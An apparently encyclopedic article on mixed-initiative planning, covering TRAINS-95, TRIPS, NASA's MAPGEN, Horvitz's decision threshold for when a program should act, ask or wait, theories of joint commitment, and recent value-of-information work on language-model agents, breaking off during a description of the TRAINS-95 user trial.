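# Mixed-initiative planning: from TRAINS, TRIPS and MAPGEN to language-model agents

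## What mixed-initiative planning is

In mixed-initiative planning, a person and a computer program build and revise a plan together, and either can propose a step, ask a question, raise a problem or change the subject. Artificial intelligence researchers developed the idea in the 1990s on problems such as routing trains and evacuating an island, and NASA later used it to plan the daily activities of two Mars rovers. Mixed-initiative planning falls between two older approaches, in which people either plan by hand and use software mainly to check the result, or give a program a description of the problem and take the finished plan it returns.

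### Planning as search

In this field, a plan is a set of actions, with their order or times, meant to reach a goal. An automated planner is a program that searches for a plan using a formal model of actions, rules and resources. A classical planning problem consists of an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. The initial state lists every relevant fact that holds at the start (the van and the wedding cake are at the bakery). The goal lists the facts that must hold at the end (the cake is at the hotel). Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before anyone can carry it out, and effects, the facts it adds and removes. For example, "load the cake" requires the van and the cake to be in the same place. It removes "the cake is at the bakery" and adds "the cake is in the van".

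A state s is a set of facts, and an action a has preconditions pre(a), added facts add(a) and removed facts del(a). The action applies in s when pre(a) ⊆ s, and carrying it out produces the state (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a). A solution is a sequence of actions that can be carried out in order from the initial state and ends in a state containing every fact in the goal. The planner searches for a solution by trying actions forwards from the initial state or backwards from the goal, dropping partial sequences that cannot be extended to a solution.

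Planners for real vehicles also track times and quantities such as fuel, and they must respect constraints, which are conditions every valid plan has to meet. For example, if the school gate closes at eight, the bread must arrive before then. A preference, such as not leaving the cake in a warm van for long, makes one valid plan better than another without ruling either out.

Planning is difficult because the number of choices grows so fast. A van with five stops can visit them in 120 orders, and a van with fifteen stops in about 1.3 trillion. A good planner chooses a route without checking most of these orders, which are too many for any person to check.

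### Where push-button planning fell short

Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues write in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN* that the operator of a planning program traditionally loads the goals and initial conditions, pushes a button and waits for a complete plan. They judged this approach unacceptable for the planning software they were building for the Mars rovers. A group at the University of Rochester had already reached much the same conclusion about logistics.

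One difficulty is that there may be no complete problem to give the planner. *TRAINS-95* (Ferguson, Allen and Miller, 1996) points out that a logistics manager has too much data, and nobody can tell which small part of it matters until the plan develops. The goals also shift, and a manager who rejects a plan may never say why. *Human-Machine Collaborative Planning* (Allen and Ferguson, 2002) argues that a planner that accepts goals and returns complete plans is therefore of little use to someone who wants to state objectives bit by bit, drop a constraint and suggest part of a solution along the way. People planning together behave like this. In an informal count of one hour of recorded problem-solving talk, Ferguson and colleagues found that only 23% of the remarks added an action to the plan or refined one, while slightly more weighed up options.

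Preferences are difficult for a different reason: people often cannot write them down. The rover scientists deliberately asked for more observations than a rover could make in a day, so somebody had to decide which cuts would do the least harm. Bresina and colleagues thought it infeasible to encode all the knowledge behind such choices. Ferguson, Hayes and Sullivan organised the *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling* in 2005, and in its opening paper Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens list several ways a requirement can be left out of a planner's model. The modelling language may be unable to express the requirement, the requirement may be so specific that writing out every variant would be impractical, or the modellers may forget it until they see a "solution" that breaks it. The last case matters for design because a person can spot a fault in a proposed plan that she could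 never have listed beforehand.

The same workshop's organisers also describe problems with manual planning, which takes large teams of trained experts, scales badly, and is slow, expensive and prone to error. But in *Mixed-Initiative Planning for Space Exploration Missions* (2007), Kichkaylo, vanBuskirk and colleagues noted that humans still often did mission-critical planning, partly because experts think about contingencies and the likelihood of failure.

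Mission control had another reason to use mixed-initiative planning, apart from the quality of the plan. The person responsible for a rover's day had to present the plan at an approval meeting, defend it and sign it off. In early user tests, operators found plans built entirely by the software too hard to analyse in the time they had.

The people making this case were building mixed-initiative systems, and the support for it is uneven. It rests on observations from user tests and on the Rochester claim, which is an argument backed by an informal count. Neither implies that push-button planning fails everywhere. A planner can solve a problem that fits entirely into its model, and Ferguson and colleagues concede that a perfect route planner would have been easy to build for their own small railway map. They argue that an assistant with such a planner would still have needed everything else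 in the system, because a manager would still change her mind and reject routes for reasons she had not stated.

### What "initiative" means

The term "mixed-initiative" came out of teaching software. Jiang and Arkin, in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, trace its first known use to Jaime Carbonell in 1970, the year of his MIT doctoral thesis, *Mixed-initiative man-computer instructional dialogues*. Conventional teaching programs stored "frames" of text, questions and expected answers that a teacher had entered in advance. In *AI in CAI* (1970), where CAI stands for computer-assisted instruction, Carbonell described a program that drew on a network of facts and concepts to generate its own questions and answer the student's. The initiative was mixed because both the program and the student could ask and answer questions.

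By the late 1990s, the term "mixed-initiative" had become part of a wider debate about software. One camp wanted intelligent agents that would do everything for the user, and the other wanted better graphical interfaces that left the user in control. Marti Hearst, introducing *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a 1999 set of essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues, suggested that the idea might bridge the two approaches. One of the essays, *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction* (Horvitz, 1999), defines mixed-initiative methods as those that allow an "efficient, natural interleaving" of what the user and the software each contribute, so that together they reach a solution. Later authors adopted this definition. James Allen's definition adds that the parties need not fix their roles in advance and can negotiate them as they work.

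Neither definition explains what initiative is. Ferguson and Allen (2006), in *Mixed-Initiative Systems for Collaborative Problem Solving*, define it as "the ability to direct the group's behavior". In planning, this means the power to direct the joint work at a given moment, whether by proposing, asking, warning, acting or changing the subject. Initiative can pass from one party to the other between two sentences, and it is separate from how much work each party does. For example, if a person tells a program to avoid Toledo and it compares a thousand routes in response, the program does nearly all the work, but only the person has taken the initiative.

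Researchers still disagree about how much initiative the machine must have. Jiang and Arkin call initiative mixed only when each team member has the authority to seize control from the other, and they complain that in many robots described as mixed-initiative, only the human can. MAPGEN, the rover software, would struggle to meet that definition, since it built plans only when the user asked and did not request the user's help while planning. But it enforced constraints continuously, so when a user moved one activity, the program moved others to keep the plan valid. It easily meets Horvitz's definition. A yes-or-no test doesn't show which decisions each side may take unasked, which is the more interesting question.

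### Three questions about a shared plan

Suppose a bakery's owner and her driver are planning Friday's fifteen deliveries together. She knows the customers, and he knows the roads. They have to settle who takes the initiative and when, what she can see of the plan, and what happens when she changes it. The same three questions arise when a program takes the driver's place in the planning.

She begins with the wedding cake for the hotel. He breaks in to say that the river bridge closes at nine. He has taken the initiative by offering, unasked, a fact the plan must account for. His timing matters as much as the fact. The remark is welcome while the route is undecided, a nuisance if she is on the phone to a customer, and nearly useless once the van is on the wrong side of the river. A program in his role needs a rule for when to speak. It might only check the finished plan and raise alarms,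 as INSPECT did for the air campaign plans that Valente, Blythe and colleagues describe in *On the Role of Humans in Enterprise Control Systems*. Or it might weigh the expected benefit of speaking up against the drawbacks, as in Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, where a program chooses this way whether to act, ask or wait.

Plan visibility is how much of the plan, and of the reasons behind it, the person can see and understand. If the driver keeps the round in his head and names only the next stop, the owner can't notice that the cake will ride around for two hours. A written list with times lets her catch it. If the list also gives reasons (the school comes early because its gate closes at eight), she can tell which stops are free to move. But showing everything gives people more to read. Rover planners dealt with this by building the plan in small chunks and making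 sense of each chunk before adding another.

Now she moves the hotel to the top of the list. The driver could accept the change without comment, in which case the school's bread may arrive at a locked gate. He could refuse it. He could work out the best possible round with the hotel first and bring back a list with the other stops rearranged. Or he could put the hotel first, shift the two stops that have to shift and leave the others alone. Allen and Ferguson argue for this last response, which they call plan stability, because a system that computes a new optimum after every change may overturn the whole plan each time and leave the person confused and frustrated. A common name for the technique is minimal perturbation, which means answering an edit with a valid plan close to the one the user had. That plan may be a longer drive than the best one. If no valid round has the hotel first and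 the bread at the school by eight, the driver should explain to her that those two requests conflict.

*Seven Aspects of Mixed-Initiative Reasoning* (Tecuci, Boicu and Cox, 2007) divides the subject more finely, into task, control, awareness, communication, personalization, architecture and evaluation. Control covers who leads, and awareness covers much of what the person can see. User edits deserve a separate question in planning because a plan, unlike most of a conversation, remains available for both parties to change.

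### The systems in order

- 1995: TRAINS-95, built at Rochester, let a person route trains across a map of eastern North America together with a program, by speaking, typing or pointing.
- 1995: For the American military research agencies ARPA and Rome Laboratory, Drabble and Tate (1995), in *O-Plan Mixed Initiative Planning Capabilities and Protocols*, set out how a user could take part in the work of O-Plan, an automated planner from the University of Edinburgh.
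- 1998: TRIPS, the Rochester group's successor to TRAINS, helped a user plan the evacuation of a fictitious island before a hurricane arrived.
- 2004: NASA landed the rovers Spirit and Opportunity and used MAPGEN to plan their days, an experience that, according to Bresina and Morris (2007), in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations*, influenced the design of the ground software for the next Mars rover.
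- Mid-2020s: Developers of language-model agents, in which a large language model carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser, began to show users a plan they could edit before the agent acted.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Knowledge about these systems comes from very different kinds of evidence. Theory shows what a program ought to do if certain assumptions hold, but not whether they do. Recorded conversations show how people plan with each other, though they may talk differently to a machine. More than 100 people used TRAINS-95 at conferences, workshops and in experiments, which showed that newcomers could operate it. Without a comparison group, the trial could not show that it helped anyone plan better. Military exercises involve professionals working on realistic problems without the real consequences. Mission operations do have those consequences,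 but nobody flies the same mission again without the software for comparison.

Only controlled experiments, which give comparable people the same task with and without some feature, can show that the feature caused a difference, but they usually use small tasks and inexperienced participants. It also helps to check what the experimenters set out to prove. Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens quote one team that said it aimed to show that "some people can guide search, not that most people can". Ferguson and Allen add that in any kind of trial, users are unpredictable and a strong component can make up for a weak one, so a good result for the whole system is weak evidence of which part was responsible.

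## Theories of when a machine should act, ask or wait

The bakery's driver relies on tact and experience to judge when to mention the bridge. Researchers have offered two kinds of theory about how a program could make the same judgement. Under decision theory, the program treats the user's goal as unknown and picks the response with the highest expected value. In theories of teamwork, a commitment between two parties determines what each must tell the other.

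### Horvitz's threshold

Horvitz developed his rule using LookOut, a scheduling assistant for Microsoft's e-mail program Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated how likely she was to want her calendar. It could then do nothing, ask whether she wanted help, or draft an appointment from the dates in the message.

Let p be the probability that the user has a goal G, given the evidence. The program either acts (A) or does not (¬A), and the user either has the goal or does not (¬G), which makes four outcomes. Each outcome has a utility u, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. The expected utility of a choice is the average of its two possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

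- acting: p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)
- doing nothing: p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

Plotted against p, each of these is a straight line. Doing nothing normally wins when p is near 0 and acting wins when p is near 1, so the lines cross somewhere in between. Setting the two expressions equal gives the crossing point, p*:

p* = c / (c + m)

Here c = u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G) is the harm of acting when the user did not want it, and m = u(A,G) − u(¬A,G) is the harm of failing to help when she did. The program should act when p is above the threshold p*, which is 0.5 if the two harms are equal and 0.9 if unwanted help is nine times as bad as missing help.

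The expected utility of asking is a third line, p × u(D,G) + (1 − p) × u(D,¬G), where D is dialogue. A needless question usually does less harm than a needless action, but asking before a wanted action is slightly worse than just acting. Asking therefore tends to have the highest expected utility at intermediate values of p.

Suppose a bakery's owner drags the hotel to the top of Friday's list of stops. A planning program has to decide whether she also wants it to re-time the others.

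| Program's response | She wants the stops re-timed | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| Re-time them | 1 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |
| Ask her | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Doing nothing when she wanted help scores 0.4 because she can still re-time the stops herself. If p is the probability that she wants help, re-timing is worth p and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.6p. These are equal at p = 0.625, so a program that could not ask should act above that point. Asking is worth 0.8 + 0.1p, so a program that can ask should wait when p is below about 0.29, ask when it is between about 0.29 and 0.89, and act when it is higher. At p = 0.7, the program should check with her if it can ask, and re-time the stops if it cannot.

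The thresholds depend on the situation. If the owner is on the phone and a needless question scores 0.5 instead of 0.8, the range for asking shrinks to between 0.5 and about 0.83. Asking is never the best choice if a needless question scores below about 0.17. If one click reverses an unwanted re-timing, so that it scores 0.7 instead of 0, the program should act from 0.5 upwards and ask only between 0.29 and 0.5. Horvitz notes that the threshold for acting rises when the user is deep in another task and falls when the user is in a hurry.

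LookOut also delayed its offers of help to give people time to read. Horvitz measured how long people read a message before opening the calendar and found that this time increased with message length, up to a limit, so the program based its delay on the length of the message. When it could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. A planner could similarly propose the part of a plan it can determine with confidence.

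### What an answer is worth

Horvitz's rule takes the utilities of asking as given. Decision theorists have a way to calculate them, called the value of information: how much better the program can expect to do once it has the answer. *Value of Information* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents. For each question the agent might put, it computes

(expected utility of the best action after the answer) − (expected utility of the best action now) − (cost of asking)

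and it puts the question with the highest result, or simply acts if no result is above zero. In the bakery example at p = 0.5, the best the program can do without asking is 0.7. A truthful answer would let it choose correctly and score 1, a gain of 0.3. The question costs 0.1 if she wants the stops re-timed and 0.2 if she does not, or 0.15 on average, so it is worth asking. At p = 0.2 the gain is 0.12 and the cost 0.18, and the program should keep quiet.

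On this calculation, a question has no value if every possible answer leads to the same action, even if the answer would greatly reduce uncertainty. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) compared choosing questions this way with choosing them to reduce uncertainty. In their method, a language model lists several guesses about what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer under each guess and estimates how good the resulting action would be. On ambiguous factual questions, with GPT-5.4-mini as the model, methods that asked to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

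The test closest to planning involved cooking tasks for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When the method had examples of other users to draw on, it satisfied 56% to 59% of these preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask good questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. In the factual task, it was also the only method that asked fewer questions when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards. If mistakes are easy to fix, acting can be a way to get missing information.

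*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) makes two further changes to Horvitz's rule. First, it includes the chance to help later, with more evidence, in the value of staying silent. Second, it restricts which actions the program can consider. A pure utility calculation can justify any action if the benefit is large enough, so the paper first removes every action that the user has not authorised or that carries too high a risk of severe harm, and then chooses the best of the rest. Under this rule, the bakery program may ask whether it can text the hotel about a new delivery time, but it may not send the text without permission, however high p is.

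### Collaboration as a joint commitment

Horvitz's rule treats the user's goal as a hidden fact for the program to guess. Philosophers and computer scientists who study teamwork focus more on goals that two parties adopt together. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts a convoy with ordinary traffic, in which drivers coordinate by obeying signs but are not a team.

In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) ask what distinguishes a convoy from ordinary traffic. Suppose driver A is leading driver B home, and both know that each intends to do his part as long as the other does. This commitment is too weak to hold the convoy together. If A realises he does not know where B lives, he has to give up the goal, and he is then free to speed away. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. Even if neither mistake happens, each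 driver has reason to worry that the other is about to make one.

Their remedy begins with a single person's commitment. Someone has a persistent goal p if she believes p is not yet true, wants it to become true, and keeps wanting it until she believes that it is true, that it never will be, or that her reason for wanting it no longer holds. Two people mutually believe something if both believe it, both believe that the other believes it, and so on without end. Replacing "believes" with "mutually believe" is not enough to extend the definition to two partners, because if one privately discovers that the goal is impossible, he must drop it at once, before any mutual belief exists that would release them both.

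Levesque and colleagues therefore define a weaker state. A partner has p as a weak goal if one of these holds:

- he does not yet think p is true and still wants it to come about
- he thinks p is already true and wants both of them to know it
- he thinks p can never be true and wants both of them to know it

Two partners have a joint persistent goal p if they mutually believe that p is not yet true and that both want it. They must also keep mutually believing that each has p at least as a weak goal, until they mutually believe that p is true, that it is impossible, or that the reason for it no longer holds.

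Levesque and colleagues prove that the definition implies a duty to communicate. When one partner privately learns that the goal is achieved or impossible, that partner's commitment to the goal becomes a commitment to making this known to both. If a program and a logistics officer have committed to getting supplies to a port by Friday, and the program finds that no valid plan does so, it must tell her rather than quietly substitute Saturday. The proof assumes that the partners can always eventually reach mutual belief, which a broken radio would prevent.

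A rival account, SharedPlans, came from Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner in 1990. Levesque and colleagues criticised it on the grounds that it allowed the failed convoy. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, agreed that the original version made no proper provision for commitment to a partner's success. It also struggled when the partners did not yet know how to do the whole job. In their revision, a group has a collaborative plan when:

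- its members mutually believe in a recipe for the action, which may be incomplete
- each member intends that the whole action be done and that the others succeed in their parts
- individuals or subgroups have plans for the parts

Their main example is a dinner for which Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make dessert together. Kate does not need the details of Dan's lasagna, but they must notice if both need the same pan at the same time, and they must agree on the details of the dessert. Much of this may still be undecided. Kate may know only that she is making mushroom puffs and not yet have a recipe. This is closer to mixed-initiative planning than the convoy example, because a plan under construction is always incomplete and the partners have to decide together what to fill in.

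### "I want to purchase an LCD projector"

Ferguson and Allen turned these ideas into a working assistant for office tasks. Their main example begins when a user says, "I want to purchase an LCD projector for my class." The system considers three readings:

1. She is reporting a wish. The system could reply "OK" and make a note of it.
2. She is telling the system about a goal she is pursuing on her own. "Good luck with that" would be a suitable reply.
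3. She is proposing that she and the system adopt the purchase as a joint goal.

The system chooses between its options using the conversation so far and what it knows about the user. It prefers the proposal where possible, since it is meant to be an assistant. Before accepting a request, it checks whether it knows of a task that matches. A more sophisticated version could also check whether the request makes sense. For example, a user who asked for a projector at nine in the morning and asks again at five may have forgotten the first request.

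Once the system has accepted, its description of purchasing includes a requirement that both parties know the budget and know that they agree on it. It works through five steps:

1. If they already agree on a budget, the requirement is met.
2. Otherwise, if the system has already committed itself to a figure, it informs her.
3. Otherwise, if the system would like a particular figure, it proposes that.
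4. Otherwise, if it believes she has a figure in mind, it checks that with her.
5. Otherwise, it asks her.

Suppose the system reaches the last step and she replies, "Fifteen hundred dollars." It treats this as a proposal too. If it knows that only $1,000 is available, it should reject the figure and explain why. If it accepts the figure, it replies "OK", records that they agree and carries on with the purchase.

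Ferguson and Allen (2005), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Systems for Collaborative Problem-Solving*, describe a system that asks when it has a goal and lacks something the goal requires, without a rule telling it to take the initiative. They say the designer can raise the level of initiative by giving the system less of the knowledge its tasks need, or lower it by giving more. They contrast this with the usual design of the time, in which each remark by the user set off one pass through the software and produced one reply. Such a program has no goals of its own between remarks, so nothing prompts it to speak first.

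LookOut, by contrast, prompts the user when it infers that the user probably wants something. The five steps don't account for the disruption of interrupting, so as written they would have the system ask about the budget while the user is on the phone. Horvitz's rule does account for it, but requires a program to report that a shared goal has become impossible only if the designer gives silence a low enough utility. A system can combine the two theories, using the commitment to determine what it must tell the user and the utilities to determine when.

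### Does it have to be conversation?

Ferguson and Allen argued for spoken language as the interface, writing that they "can't see any other interface being both flexible enough and expressive enough" for mixed-initiative work with a reasonably intelligent system. They said that people find speech efficient and need little or no training to use it. They also wanted to learn how people collaborate, which is a good reason to study conversation but has no bearing on whether a planner needs it.

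Ferguson and Allen offered no comparison with other interfaces, and their position was softer than the quotation suggests. In the same article, they set two conditions under which a graphical interface could support collaboration. The interface must explicitly represent the context it displays, including what stands out on the screen, what information it conveys and how the items relate to each other. It must also treat the user's actions as meaningful communication. For instance, when the owner drags the hotel to the top of the list, the program must register a proposal that the hotel come first, not just a move from row seven to row one.

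These conditions seem right, and they weaken the claim. If a user can express a proposal by dragging, conversation is only one of several ways to meet the requirements. Finding out which works best for a given edit takes experiments, such as later ones that compared typed instructions with direct editing of an agent's plan.

### Where the numbers come from

Horvitz's algebra is simple, but its inputs are hard to obtain. He trained LookOut's classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and it kept learning from which messages led the user to open her calendar. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could replace them or set the two thresholds directly.

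Small disagreements about utilities matter. In the bakery example, raising the score for doing nothing when the owner wanted help from 0.4 to 0.7 moves the threshold for acting without asking from 0.625 to about 0.77. Few people could say with confidence which score is right. A user can avoid choosing scores by setting the thresholds directly, but then she has to guess how often she wants the program to interrupt her, and she may find out only after the interruptions annoy her.

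It is hard to estimate p from a user's behavior. Tang and colleagues point out that a program can observe the user rejecting a poor suggestion, but when it stays silent it may never learn that she needed help. LookOut could sometimes detect this, because a user who opened the calendar herself revealed that it had missed something. Planning rarely provides so clear a signal, since a plan's owner who overlooks a better route leaves no record of having missed it. Tang and colleagues also show that a fixed threshold on p can fail even when p is accurate, because a poor or risky suggestion may not be worth making however much the user needs help.

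Language models can now supply estimates for goals that nobody listed in advance, which LookOut's classifier could not do. But in the experiments of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, the model produced the guesses and scored the outcomes, the researchers set the penalty for asking, and another language model played the user. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. This suggests the simulation is reasonable for factual questions, but it doesn't show how a tired or impatient person would react to being asked. The researchers propose testing with real users next.

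### Did anyone run the logic?

Programmers mostly used the theories of teamwork as guides rather than having computers execute them directly. Levesque and colleagues did not explore computational uses of their theory. Grosz and Kraus state that they intended their formalisation as a specification for designing agents, not as input to a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from logical axioms. Ferguson and Allen's system could reason about beliefs and goals, but it did not have a full theorem prover for the logic. They describe the five steps as a compiled, or condensed, version of the formal definitions.

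Some researchers tried to derive conversation by deduction. Ferguson and Allen doubted that Sadek's system, which answered simple questions on specific topics, would cope with less constrained conversation. They expected any differences between their own work and STAPLE, a 2006 system based directly on the theory of joint intention, to be in the practicalities of language.

Mutual belief requires an endless series of beliefs about beliefs, and the office assistant in effect treats an "OK" as enough to establish it. This is sensible, and people do the same. But the convoy is guaranteed to hold together only under the full definition, and a program that relies on an "OK" can still be wrong about what the user agreed to.

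### Large plans

LookOut dealt with one service for one message, and the office example covers one budget. A plan with two hundred activities raises problems that neither theory was designed to handle. If forty of those activities each involve a doubt worth asking about, a program following Horvitz's rule would ask all forty questions, and the user would probably give up. Tang and colleagues address this by capping the total burden of interruptions over time, but a cap does not determine which doubts the program should raise together or how they interact.

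Deciding when to ask also gets harder. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that value-of-information theories all predict that a question's value depends on when the program asks it, but that none included measurements. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method looks only one step ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only in combination with another. In the cooking tasks, it asked all its questions before committing to a plan, so the user had no draft to react to.

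The difficulty with joint commitment is deciding what the partners need to agree on. Kate and Dan can leave each other's dishes alone only because they can spot a clash over a pan, and in a large plan, finding the clashes is most of the work. Ferguson and Allen suggest that the system could decide what needs agreement as it goes along, derive it from general principles, or have programmers list it in advance. They also consider that the user and the system might first have to agree on what they need to agree on.

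## Planning by conversation: the TRAINS and TRIPS systems

Researchers at the University of Rochester recorded people planning together to study what a planner and its user need to tell each other. From 1990 they built a series of programs that planned by conversation, and tested two of them, TRAINS-95 and TRAINS-96, on newcomers in the laboratory.

### Listening to people plan

In the recordings, one person played the manager of a small railway freight business, who had goods to deliver, and another played the computer. *Integrating Natural Language Understanding and Plan Reasoning in the TRAINS-93 Conversation System* (Traum, Allen and colleagues, 1994) reproduces a conversation in which the manager wants a boxcar of oranges in Bath by eight in the morning. The manager works out aloud that the boxcar has to go to Corning, where the oranges are, and that it needs an engine, stopping three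 times to ask "Right?" The plan sends an engine from Avon to Dansville to collect the boxcar, on to Corning to load it and then to Bath. The person playing the computer says little more than "okay" and "right".

Even this exchange is hard for a program to follow. A speaker who says "There are oranges at Corning" might be informing the listener of a fact, checking that the listener agrees, asking whether it is so, or suggesting that they use those oranges. The listener needs to know the plan to tell which. Traum and colleagues also noticed that people described their plans in no systematic order, jumping to whichever part seemed important at the time.

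Peter Heeman and James Allen assembled about eight hours of such conversations. For their informal count, Ferguson and colleagues took one hour of these and sorted the remarks by what each one did:

| What the remark did | Share of remarks |
|---|---|
| Evaluated or compared options | 25% |
| Suggested a course of action | 23% |
| Established the state of the world | 13% |
| Clarified or confirmed what someone had said | 13% |
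| Discussed how to go about the problem | 10% |
| Summarised a course of action | 10% |
| Identified problems or alternatives | 7% |

Ferguson and colleagues do not report whether a second person sorted the remarks the same way, so the two-point gap between the top categories means little. The counts also don't measure importance, since one suggestion can shape a plan more than several confirmations. But the main finding would hold even if many remarks were sorted wrongly. A program that could only add actions to a plan would have been no use for about three-quarters of the conversation.

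Ferguson and colleagues also predicted that people working with a computer would spend even more of their remarks comparing options, because a computer can carry out more and larger analyses. They expected people in a realistic setting to spend more of their remarks establishing facts. An hour of talk between people of roughly equal ability cannot confirm either prediction.

People planning together discuss plans that are unfinished, inefficient or mistaken, so a program has to represent such plans to take part. Classical planners handle only plans that work. In his 1995 doctoral thesis, which he summarises in *Publications by George Ferguson*, Ferguson treated a plan as an argument that certain actions, under certain conditions, will achieve certain goals. An argument can be wrong, and someone can dispute one of its assumptions without rejecting the rest. For example, the plan for the oranges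 assumes that the engine will still be at Avon when the work begins. If the program records this assumption, it can explain what went wrong if the engine is elsewhere.

### Offering a plan early

From the recordings, Ferguson and colleagues drew a model of how two parties plan together. It has four steps:

1. Focus: identify the goal under discussion.
2. Gather constraints: collect the conditions and preferences that bear on this goal, and choose resources.
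3. Instantiate a solution: produce a complete solution as soon as it is possible to do so efficiently.
4. Criticise, correct or accept: if someone suggests a change, return to step 2. If the solution is acceptable, return to step 1 with a new goal.

Step 3 differs from the usual practice of planning programs at the time. Many of them followed a strategy called least commitment, in which the planner postpones each choice until something forces it. When asked to get a train to Syracuse, such a planner might record that some engine must arrive there by some route, and leave both open. It seldom has to undo a choice, but it gives the user little to react to. Ferguson and colleagues preferred to have the program pick an engine and a route immediately and show the result. They called this provisional solution a "straw plan" and compared it to a draft policy, which a committee can discuss more easily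 than an empty page.

They argue that a straw plan draws out preferences the user has not stated and perhaps could not have stated. Allen, Miller and colleagues add a practical reason in *Robust Understanding in a Dialogue System* (1996). Their program often misrecognized the user's speech, and they judged that correcting a poor plan is usually easier than repeatedly trying to explain a perfect one. They applied the same policy to ambiguous remarks, having the program choose one interpretation and risk a mistake instead of asking what the user meant.

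In terms of Horvitz's rule, this policy assumes that a wrong guess does little harm because the user can correct it with a sentence. This holds only if the program understands corrections. Allen and colleagues recognised this, put a lot of work into handling corrections, and said they would test in later systems whether the policy was right.

### A session with TRAINS-95

TRAINS-95 showed the manager a map of cities joined by railway lines, with engines at some of the cities. The manager had to get trains to a given set of cities, and problems such as bad weather arose along the way.

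In the session that Ferguson and colleagues print, the manager begins by naming three destinations, Detroit, Syracuse and Montreal, and the program highlights them on the map. The manager then asks to send the trains from Chicago to Detroit, which settles the goal to work on first. The program immediately draws a route through Toledo and, in the same reply, warns that bad weather at the Toledo terminal will delay the trains by five hours. The program has no information about whether time matters on this trip, so it leaves the decision to the manager. The manager says the delay is fine and moves on without having to explain why.

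The manager next asks to go from Atlanta to Syracuse. This time the program has no straw plan to offer and asks for a route. The manager suggests going via Charleston and Pittsburgh. The program draws a route that also passes through Cincinnati and warns of construction delays there. The manager then asks for Charleston and Buffalo "instead", and the program redraws the route. To make such a change, the program first works out which route the remark concerns. It then adds the new constraint, drops weaker ones if necessary (such as a wish to avoid congested cities), and looks for a route that changes the existing plan as little as possible. The manager accepts the new route, asks for another from Philadelphia to Montreal, and ends the session.

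The program took the initiative three times in this session, giving two warnings and asking one question. The researchers had deliberately weakened the route planner to force the manager and the program to interact, which helps explain the question. The planner could only plan stretches of fewer than four hops between cities, and it chose at random among the routes it found. In another session, the program asked for a route from Detroit to Washington because the trip was too long for it to plan alone. The sessions therefore show how a program can ask for help when it is stuck, but not how often a capable planner would need to ask.

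Allen and colleagues deliberately printed sessions that went badly, because readers learn little from smooth ones about how a system handles unplanned remarks from new users. In the Detroit session, the program drew a route to Washington and warned of delays at Scranton and Baltimore. The user replied, "No, let's take the train from Detroit to Washington via Cincinnati." The speech recogniser output "now" instead of "no" and missed "Cincinnati", so the remark looked like an approval followed by a new request.

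The program used the plan to rule this out. In the plan, the engine under discussion had already left Detroit, so the user could not be extending its route from there. No other engine was at Detroit, so the user could not be starting a new route either. The program concluded that the user was correcting the old route. It had detected no new constraint, but it had just mentioned two delays, so it guessed that the user wanted to avoid them and drew a new route around them. The user accepted this and gave up on Cincinnati. The program had misinterpreted the request but still produced a useful route because it was working from their shared goal.

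### Coping with misheard words

Speech recognition in the mid-1990s was poor, and the researchers deliberately used a model unsuited to their task to see whether the rest of the system could cope with the extra errors. They ran Sphinx-II, a recogniser from Carnegie Mellon University, with a model trained on people booking flights. Its vocabulary included irrelevant words such as "DC3" and "Riyadh". Training the model on recordings of their own railway conversations would have cut the word error rate from 30% to 20%.

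Four stages then turned the recogniser's output into a change to the plan:

- **Correcting the words.** A second program looked for the words the user had most probably said. Given the recognised words O, it chose the sequence S with the highest value of Prob(O|S) × Prob(S). Prob(S) is how likely a user of the system is to say S, and Prob(O|S) is how likely the recogniser is to turn S into O. When a user said "let's go via Detroit", the recogniser produced "let's go P.M. to try". The corrector changed "try" to "Detroit" but could not repair "P.M."
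- **Finding speech acts.** The parser, which analyses the structure of sentences, did not insist on complete ones. It looked for the shortest series of speech acts, such as confirming, suggesting or requesting, that accounted for the words. From one badly garbled remark it recovered a confirmation and a request to move a train from Albany, and the program then asked where the train should go.
- **Relating them to the conversation.** Other modules worked out which engine or city the user meant and matched the speech acts against rules, with the most specific rules first. A fragment such as "to Avon" could count as a suggestion to extend the current route or as a new goal.
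- **Updating the plan.** The problem solver passed the result to the route planner, and a generator decided whether to reply in speech, on the map or both. It kept track of what the user already knew to avoid repeating it.

Ferguson and colleagues treated every form of input as language, so the program processed typed words and mouse clicks the same way as speech. This gave the program a single record of the conversation. It also made the program's understanding depend heavily on which route it and the user were discussing at the time, which caused trouble when users wanted to return to an earlier one.

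### What the trial of TRAINS-95 showed

Sixteen undergraduates from computer science courses took part in the trial, and none had used the system before. They watched a 2.4-minute tutorial and practised briefly with speech and keyboard. Each then worked through the same five routing problems in the same order, alternating between speech and keyboard for the first four and choosing either for the last. The researchers measured how long each student took to reach a plan, and judged the plan by the trains' travel time.

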